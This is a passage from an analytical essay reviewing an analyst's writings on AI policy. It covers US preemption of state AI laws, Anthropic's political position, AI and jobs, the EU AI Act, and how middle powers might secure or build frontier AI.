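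The best argument for a single federal rule is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can set terms for people who never elected its legislature. CFR counts more than 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, and even a company that can afford to comply has to keep track of them all. In his order, which the law firm Covington summarises, Trump also argues that excessive state rules could make the US lose its lead in AI. Josh Vlasto, spokesman for an AI industry super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), made a similar case to Semafor for its article *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

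Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has offered little to replace them. The number of introduced bills is also a poor measure of the burden, since most bills die. The three frontier laws above apply to a few very large companies and have mostly similar requirements, and a developer that reports within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. States can also try ideas that Congress might later copy, such as the Illinois audits. Some conservatives object to preemption on principle. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, wrote that states must keep the right to regulate AI "and anything else".

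For now the defenders have the stronger argument, though that could change if states start imposing conflicting audits or technical standards. Leicht wants Congress to pass strict federal rules on a narrow set of frontier risks and, in return, preempt state law more broadly. He expects a chance for such a deal early in 2027, when few members of the new Congress will be content to have done nothing on AI. He worries that negotiations will produce broad preemption with little substance, plus a few provisions on whatever harm is in the news. He thinks Trump would probably sign the result because a veto would hurt Vance's chances in 2028.

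The Democrats won the midterms, so waiting has helped them, and they can presumably demand more in return for preemption. Leicht expects the chance to pass it to end in late 2027, when the primaries begin. Hawley or DeSantis could then run against Vance's record on AI, and left-wing Democrats could attack Gavin Newsom, who can't turn against the industry without upsetting donors and supporters in California.

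### Anthropic's conflicting roles

AI companies also have to choose sides in these fights. In December 2025, Leicht argued in *Anthropic Against Itself* that Anthropic was trying to be a neutral authority on what AI does, an advocate for particular laws, and a political renegade that kept its distance from Trump, and that it could no longer be all three.

Leicht cares most about a leading developer's authority as a neutral source. If a model nearly causes a disaster, someone has to recognise it, trace it to AI and be believed. A leading developer is well placed to do this because it can see how people use its models and normally has no commercial reason to exaggerate their dangers. But Anthropic had supported SB 53, and its co-founder Jack Clark had described a strategy of making frontier AI more transparent and then using the findings to argue for further rules. When the company reported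 that hackers had used its coding tool for espionage, critics treated the report as lobbying. Leicht thought the suspicion was overdone, but saw that if sceptics discount each warning, the company is tempted to publish a more alarming one, which could deepen the suspicion. He advised Anthropic to do less politics and to keep any super PAC from depending too heavily on its money.

Anthropic instead gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Soon afterwards the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The export controls that shut down Fable 5 followed in June. Leicht had warned that distance from the administration would become damaging, and it did, but it is less clear that his advice would have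 helped. The Pentagon dispute was about limits on military use of the models, and a company that made no political donations could have had the same dispute.

Leicht's forecast of how AI laws would pass was less consistent. In this essay he expected them to pass when one side won a political fight, so a moderate company's endorsement would count for little. Five weeks later he predicted that negotiators would assemble a law from everyone's priorities. An endorsement from a company that some Democrats trust could be useful in that kind of bargaining.

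### Jobs

Leicht has long expected jobs to be the issue that brings AI into mainstream politics. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, from February 2025, he argued that jobs could crowd out everything else because people notice when they or their friends lose work, they vote on it, and parties already know how to campaign on it. When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, at the White House, the executives promised scientific breakthroughs, but reporters repeatedly asked about unemployment.

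By June he thought politicians were ready to act but had nothing to propose. In *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy* he tested each existing idea by asking whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce it as a bill the next day. A universal basic income would replace lost wages, but most Americans opposed it in 2020, and people who have lost their economic leverage can't stop a government from cutting it. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, but this means little to voters who have never wanted any. Leicht liked the idea of steering AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, but companies were investing in autonomous agents. Bans on using AI for certain jobs would slow automation only until less restricted competitors pulled ahead.

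Leicht argued in *AI & Jobs: Two Phases Of Automation* that the early stages of mass displacement by AI would look like any other wave of automation, and only later look existential. The evidence for drastic measures might therefore arrive only when it is too late to prepare them.

In *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?*, from August 2025, he predicted that Democrats would turn against AI over jobs sooner than Republicans. Democrats already campaign against corporate power, so attacking AI companies suits them, while Republicans can't easily campaign against a boom they are presiding over. The workers most exposed are young, urban and white-collar, and many of them vote Democratic. Republicans can also tell their own voters that data centres will bring them construction and factory jobs.

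His answer to the missing policy came in June 2026, with Dean Ball. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *Betting on Humans*, start from the view that nobody knows whether AI will end most human work or change it as earlier machines did. They oppose measures that would fix today's jobs in place, such as automation bans, job guarantees and mandatory reviews before layoffs. They cite research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others on how strict employment protection holds back innovation. They propose:

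- **Tax parity:** move some of the tax burden from payrolls to capital investment in AI, without raising more revenue overall, so that the tax system stops favouring software over staff.
- **Training:** support state and local programmes run with employers who need the skills now. They are sceptical of most retraining schemes.
- **Measurement:** rebuild labour statistics with modern data and give government economists privileged access to AI companies' usage records.
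- **A junior job subsidy:** let employers deduct part of a new worker's wage from their taxes, for example 50 percent at first, falling by ten points a year over five years. The whole scheme would expire after perhaps a decade.
- **Corporate tax:** raise corporate income tax and make it more uniform, to pay for all this wherever the profits from AI end up. They reject a tax on AI usage because it would punish firms that adopt AI to stay competitive.

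The subsidy is the boldest of these proposals and the least finished. Leicht and Ball argue that firms may stop hiring juniors for a few years, before they learn how to use them alongside AI, and that a generation could miss the start of its careers. But American employers can already deduct wages as a business expense, so the subsidy would have to be an extra deduction or a tax credit. At the current 21 percent federal corporate rate, an extra deduction starting at half of a $60,000 salary would save a profitable firm $6,300 in the first year and $1,260 in the fifth. That seems unlikely to protect a job that AI can do for much less. A start-up without profits would get nothing straight away. A credit could be far more generous, but at a far higher cost to the government. Leicht and Ball call their version naive and say others should work out the details, but whether the idea works depends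 on the size of the subsidy.

In December, Leicht wanted Anthropic to be an authoritative source on AI's effects, including its effects on work. But six months later, in their section on measurement, he and Ball wrote that AI developers alone are "untrustworthy narrators" on jobs, because so much of their future revenue depends on selling to white-collar employers. The later view is more convincing, since even a company with no political agenda would have that commercial interest.

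The data so far support Leicht and Ball's focus on young workers better than they support claims of a general jobs crisis. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young*, found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed American jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount shows no discernible drop, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). This is roughly the pattern Leicht and Ball worry about, with fewer openings but few layoffs. It could have other causes, and Statistics Canada found that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls claims of harm to particular groups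 premature.

Many voters are already concerned about AI, though economists still disagree about its effect on jobs. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI. AP-NORC titled its October 2026 poll report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats* lists jobs among people's main worries, alongside creativity and mental health.

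Even so, the backlash has not taken the form Leicht expected. Its main target in 2026 was data centres, and it has produced sceptics in both parties, where he had expected Republicans to hold together better. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, written during the midterm campaign, found no state or federal bill that dealt with mass displacement. Most labour bills concerned workplace surveillance and automated hiring or firing. His complaint about politics without policy was therefore still accurate a year later, though politicians had not rushed to fill the gap with bad ideas, as he had feared they would.

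Leicht told ChinaTalk over the summer that he expected AI to play a fairly quiet part in the midterms, and that politicians would act after seeing the post-election polling. The Democratic victory doesn't show that voters punished anyone over AI, and he had warned in January against reading too much into such results. Even so, when tech shares fell on 5 November, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that one of investors' worries was whether the new Congress would slow data centre construction.

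## What Europe and other middle powers should do about frontier AI

Leicht wants middle powers to buy frontier AI from American companies, on terms that Washington would find hard to break, and to stay useful enough as industrial partners that they can afford it. He prefers this to restraining the companies through international rules or building a competitor, though he finds building a competitor more tempting than he used to.

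### The case against relying on global rules

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025), Leicht argued that countries would almost certainly not agree on meaningful AI treaties or institutions before dangerous systems arrive. The United States has little reason to sign anything, because its politicians can restrain AI companies at home if they want to, and they have no domestic standard they want other countries to copy. Any country that joined a Chinese initiative would look suspect in Washington. Verifying a treaty would also mean showing outsiders model weights and training runs, which the United States and China increasingly treat as strategic secrets.

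Even a perfect draft would go out of date during the negotiations, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. Leicht's example is the EU AI Act, which technical officials began as consumer market regulation. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government reopened compromises the officials had settled.

Leicht expects narrow agreements to follow specific shocks instead. The trigger might be an AI-assisted attack, a powerful model in the hands of a rogue state, an arms race that the leaders can no longer sustain, or mass migration caused by economic disruption. His favourite precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, though it didn't last. He wants researchers to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt in a crisis meeting. Chatham House, the London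 think tank, also thinks durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis.

This may be a good forecast, but as a plan it fits badly with Leicht's warning to safety advocates six weeks earlier not to count on an accident that might itself be a catastrophe. Some of his triggers, such as an unaffordable arms race, avoid that problem, but an engineered pathogen does not.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he tells AI safety advocates outside the US and China to stop using their governments to influence American developers. He thinks the call for AI "red lines" at the United Nations has gone unnoticed by most powerful decision-makers. He praises the safety groups Conjecture and ControlAI for admitting that real leverage would require middle powers to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, but says no government would agree to it. Meanwhile, American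 advocates have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European rules, and European politicians distrust people who would use scarce national influence for a global mission.

Leicht would rather have advocates appeal to national interests. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments are slow to prepare, so those governments have reason to pay for defences against AI misuse. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, a middle power can't simply tax those companies. And a government that feels cornered might start a conflict or cut off chip supplies, which would make everyone less safe.

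### His view of the EU AI Act

In the January essay, Leicht also calls the AI Act unpopular and says it preserves the best and worst assumptions of 2023. He thinks better of its rules for general-purpose models, and considers the safety and security chapter of the code of practice a very effective way to implement them. But he expects that once a rule becomes a real burden, the developer will ask the US administration to intervene and the Commission will give way. He also isn't sure that the transparency Europe gained goes far enough beyond California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

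That comparison is a little unfair to the code, which came out two months before California enacted SB 53. Congress also can't preempt the European rules as it can California's law, an advantage that matters more now than it did then. The delays Leicht complains about have mainly affected the Act's rules for high-risk uses. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission's power to fine developers over them began in August 2026. It is still unclear whether the Commission would dare to use that power on a large American company.

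### Buying frontier AI

In *Import Imperatives* (February 2026), Leicht argues that second-best models may not be enough. Firms with weaker AI could lose to foreign rivals on thin margins. Officials could struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges. Cyber defenders could face attackers using stolen or jailbroken copies of better systems. He thinks the odds of needing the best model are high enough for a responsible government to want access to it, though he doesn't claim that every use will need it.

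Most countries currently rely on subscriptions, pay-as-you-go access and free open models. A young company can change its prices or drop a product whenever it likes, and open models are usually a generation behind and depend on somebody continuing to give them away. Leicht wants governments to negotiate long-term framework agreements that cover both the state and private firms, and to decide which kind of trouble they are insuring against:

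- A supplier may raise prices or hold back its strongest version. Governments can limit this by using software and data centres that work with several developers' models.
- A supplier may ration access because computing power is scarce, or say that it is, much as oil exporters do. It helps to buy from data centres in several countries.
- A supplier may cut a country off altogether. Full protection would be ruinously expensive, but secure domestic infrastructure can keep national security systems running, and a weaker model from a dependable ally can be the fallback. He suggests that European countries could jointly keep the French developer Mistral viable for this purpose.

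Leicht doesn't want the fallback to become the main strategy. A minister who has put a few hundred million into a national champion will be tempted to wait another year for results and, in the meantime, to push domestic firms to use the champion's inferior product.

A week later, Leicht and Ball argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that to lead in using frontier AI, middle powers need to secure access to it, reform their public sectors, and control a bottleneck that the AI economy depends on. These countries also need ways to support citizens when income moves from wages to capital and from the domestic economy to foreign ones.

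### Data centres in exchange for access

By May, Leicht thought time was running out. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, but gave it only to a small group of mostly American firms because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI then restricted its own comparable model. *Cut Off* (2026) argued that such restrictions would become normal. Developers have reason to limit access, both for security and to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Each additional customer also uses scarce chips, so access to frontier AI is harder to extend than a software licence. Falling prices won't help much, because they apply to last year's capabilities while the newest ones keep getting more expensive. And once the US government controls who gets a model, it can use access as leverage in unrelated disputes.

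Leicht proposes that a country offer American companies good terms for building data centres, such as cheap energy, in return for access parity, a guarantee that its market gets frontier models on the same terms as the US commercial market. If a company breaks the contract, the host country can cut the power and leave the company with an expensive, idle data centre. If Washington tries to restrict access, the company has a reason to lobby against the restrictions.

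Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a gigawatt of capacity built within one to two years would be a great basis for such an offer. He would negotiate with the companies before negotiating with the US government, because a British–American technology deal had run into trouble after US negotiators raised food safety standards. But OpenAI also backed away from its part in the British plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices, so companies aren't obviously more reliable partners. Leicht could not name a country that already had such a guarantee.

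Speed is the other difficulty. The Carnegie Endowment's June 2026 report on computing capacity in allied countries warned that even the gigawatt-scale projects planned in Australia and France would at best match what industry leaders had built years earlier. A company might still want such a site to spread its political risk, but not if it has to wait four years.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The government lifted the order on 30 June. According to Leicht, officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and picked export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. He thinks the officials barely considered the effect on allies.

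While Fable was still offline, he told 80,000 Hours that the episode was "a red herring" in the debate over access parity. American customers had lost the model too, so a parity contract would not have been broken. He wants parity to prevent a different outcome, in which American firms have abundant frontier AI and everyone else does without.

This is right about the contract, but the contract covers little. A Japanese hospital system that depended on Fable would have lost it on the same day, with or without parity. His interviewer, Tom Reed, also mentioned a Wired report that the order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration accused of having ties to China. If so, sharing a model with an ally helped to cause the shutdown. Leicht answers that allies who want the most sensitive models will have to meet common security standards,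 including on China, and that data centres give them only marginal leverage there.

The order lasted eighteen days. A country with a decent backup model could have got through it with little damage, so the episode is a good argument for the fallback he had recommended in February.

### Industrial bottlenecks and Germany

Access to frontier AI costs money, and Leicht expects middle powers to earn that money by doing things that American AI companies can't easily do alone. In the 80,000 Hours interview he described a robot factory connected to a frontier model. The model suggests a change to a component, skilled workers make the change, and sensors measure how well it worked, which helps the model improve the next version. He thinks such a factory could be almost as hard to build as the model, in which case the factory's owner would keep a good share of the profit.

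He therefore wants governments to screen foreign takeovers of industrial firms now, and cites Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus as a buyer that understands what these firms could become. An owner who is offered billions for a business that seemed worth a few hundred million will probably sell. As in *Betting on Humans*, he prefers flexible labour markets to protecting existing jobs, here with compensation for those who lose out. He worries that a country could hold unemployment at 5 percent for a year or two and then see it jump to 15 percent when its firms fail. The figures are illustrative, and his reasoning assumes that there will be enough useful work for people to move into.

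Germany looks well placed on this view. It has skilled workers and a strong industrial base, and it depends less on services than Britain or Singapore, whose economies Leicht thinks AI agents could disrupt more easily. But it lacks growth and flexibility. Leicht says Germany would be fine on AI if it solved all its other problems, but admits he doesn't know enough to judge whether it will.

In October, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) fiercely criticized Leicht's industrial strategy. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* attacks his newer essay, *Alliance Engine*. She says he had long mocked Europe's enthusiasm for "industrial AI" and now concedes that it has some merit, provided European industry works closely with American frontier companies. She argues that this would lead to further capture, with Europe giving away permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks and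 ending up more dependent than before.

Leicht's own arguments support part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that the US could cut Europe off at much lower cost than Europe could inflict in return, and that American companies might rebuild European factories in the US if they proved too difficult to work with. But Caffarra also dismisses the idea that frontier models are central to all economic value. If she is wrong, refusing the partnership would leave Europe with its industrial data but no comparable AI to use it with.

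### The $500 billion moonshot

The Fable order led Leicht to take seriously an idea he had spent years dismissing, that US allies should build their own frontier AI developers. In *The Moonshot*, he assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can rely on the US for them. If both are true, a country needs its own developer, whatever it costs.

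Leicht imagines a coalition, because no middle power could pay for a frontier AI project or withstand American pressure alone. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be very welcome, but he expects them to protect their relationships with Washington. Members would make most of their contributions of money and infrastructure at the start, and couldn't take them back. A company organised like an American AI lab would do the work, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it and keep other officials out of its way. Governments would own the result, as they did with Airbus, and could sell shares later.

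His estimate covers four years:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Company buyouts | 25 | The useful half of the existing sector, including teams from firms like Mistral |
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, using 5–6 gigawatts |
| Energy | 13 | 3 for running costs, 10 for grids and power stations |
| Rented compute | 25 | Cloud capacity and government supercomputers until the new sites open |
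| Staff | 65 | Founders, researchers, engineers and the equity they would give up |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |
| Political compensation | 80 | Help with energy bills, dividends, industry subsidies and payments to host regions |
| Total | 486–511 | |

Leicht's budget lines add up to roughly $500 billion. He allows about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but over four years that comes to $3–4.8 billion. The energy budget looks too small. At $60 per megawatt-hour, running 5.5 gigawatts continuously would use about $2.9 billion of electricity a year, so his $3 billion pays for only about one year at full power. Neither error changes the total much, because chips and data centres make up more than half of it. He says he is no expert on those and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

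The hardest part is getting the chips, since they come from Nvidia and Washington could block the sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the US stopped chip exports to the project, the coalition would stop supplying things that American AI needs, above all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The threat also targets Nvidia, which would lose both supplies and customers and has more influence with the administration than any foreign government. The coalition would ask only to keep buying chips. Leicht also hopes that Americans won't believe in the project enough to stop it before the chips are installed.

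The shield would be weakest at the start, when the project needs it most. High-end memory chips come largely from South Korea and much chipmaking equipment comes from Japan, but Leicht doesn't expect either country to join at first. That leaves ASML and some raw materials as leverage. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the US could retaliate against the company directly. Withholding new machines would also reduce chip production only gradually, while an American export ban would hurt the project at once.

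Leicht frames the essay as both a plan and a proof that the plan is impractical, which is easy to misread. Reed introduced the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum by saying that Leicht thinks middle powers should band together and build their own models. In the interview, Leicht said he was "not sold" on doing it now and expected that it wouldn't happen. The confusion is understandable, because Leicht ends the essay by asking whether truly serious countries wouldn't launch the project anyway.

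### Cheaper plans

Leicht thinks the compromise of building a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, solves the wrong problem. If the US locks down its best models, a follower can't see what it is meant to copy, and being second won't protect anyone. If the US doesn't, a country can import better models for less money. He also told 80,000 Hours that the US government would hate a follower that gave its models away, because every dangerous capability would reach terrorists and hostile states four months later, and American companies would have only those four months to sell an exclusive product.

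But his dilemma leaves out the cases in between, which he described well in February. A supplier can ration access, raise prices or disappear for eighteen days, and a good second-rate model is useful in each case. He still thinks governments should encourage followers where ordinary economic policy can do it, but he doesn't want them to spend moonshot money on one.

The right plan depends on how much the frontier lead matters, how reliable the US is, and whether bottlenecks such as ASML give middle powers real leverage. There is a good argument that open models a few months behind the frontier will suffice, and Leicht concedes some of it. If a new material takes two years to reach production, discovering it a few months earlier doesn't help much. But he expects the lead to matter more as research and manufacturing speed up and early advantages compound. His best current example is cyber defence,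 since an attacker with a better model can do damage in days. A country could therefore reasonably pay for the best models for security work and use open ones for much of the rest, unless early advantages start to compound soon.

Forethought is more pessimistic than Leicht about American reliability. Like him, it would have middle powers start with equal commercial access, but it also wants them to use their leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the US or China disempower them. If the US won't share enough, it would have them turn to China. Leicht wants America to remain the partner of choice, although he accepts that some countries will do well by playing the US and China against each other. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by his Carnegie colleague Winter-Levy and two co-authors (2026), works through four scenarios rather than relying on one forecast.

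Guy Ward-Jackson would have middle powers start by pooling the leverage they get from their bottlenecks. The coercion shield needs such an agreement anyway, and governments would find out whether they can hold together before spending hundreds of billions on the moonshot. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that countries that can't match the US or China individually can still preserve meaningful choices by acting together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help organise this cooperation, though Leicht thinks Britain is one of the countries most likely to prefer a private deal with Washington. A blueprint from Oxford researchers goes further and, like the moonshot, proposes multinational development of advanced AI, which it intends as a practical plan.

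Leicht says he would switch to the moonshot if governments actually wanted to build a frontier lab and the US either blocked access deals or stopped chips from reaching data centres in allied countries. Waiting for that evidence would make the moonshot more expensive. In June he guessed that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, bringing the total to $600 billion or more by December 2026, as chips became scarcer and American labs pulled further ahead.
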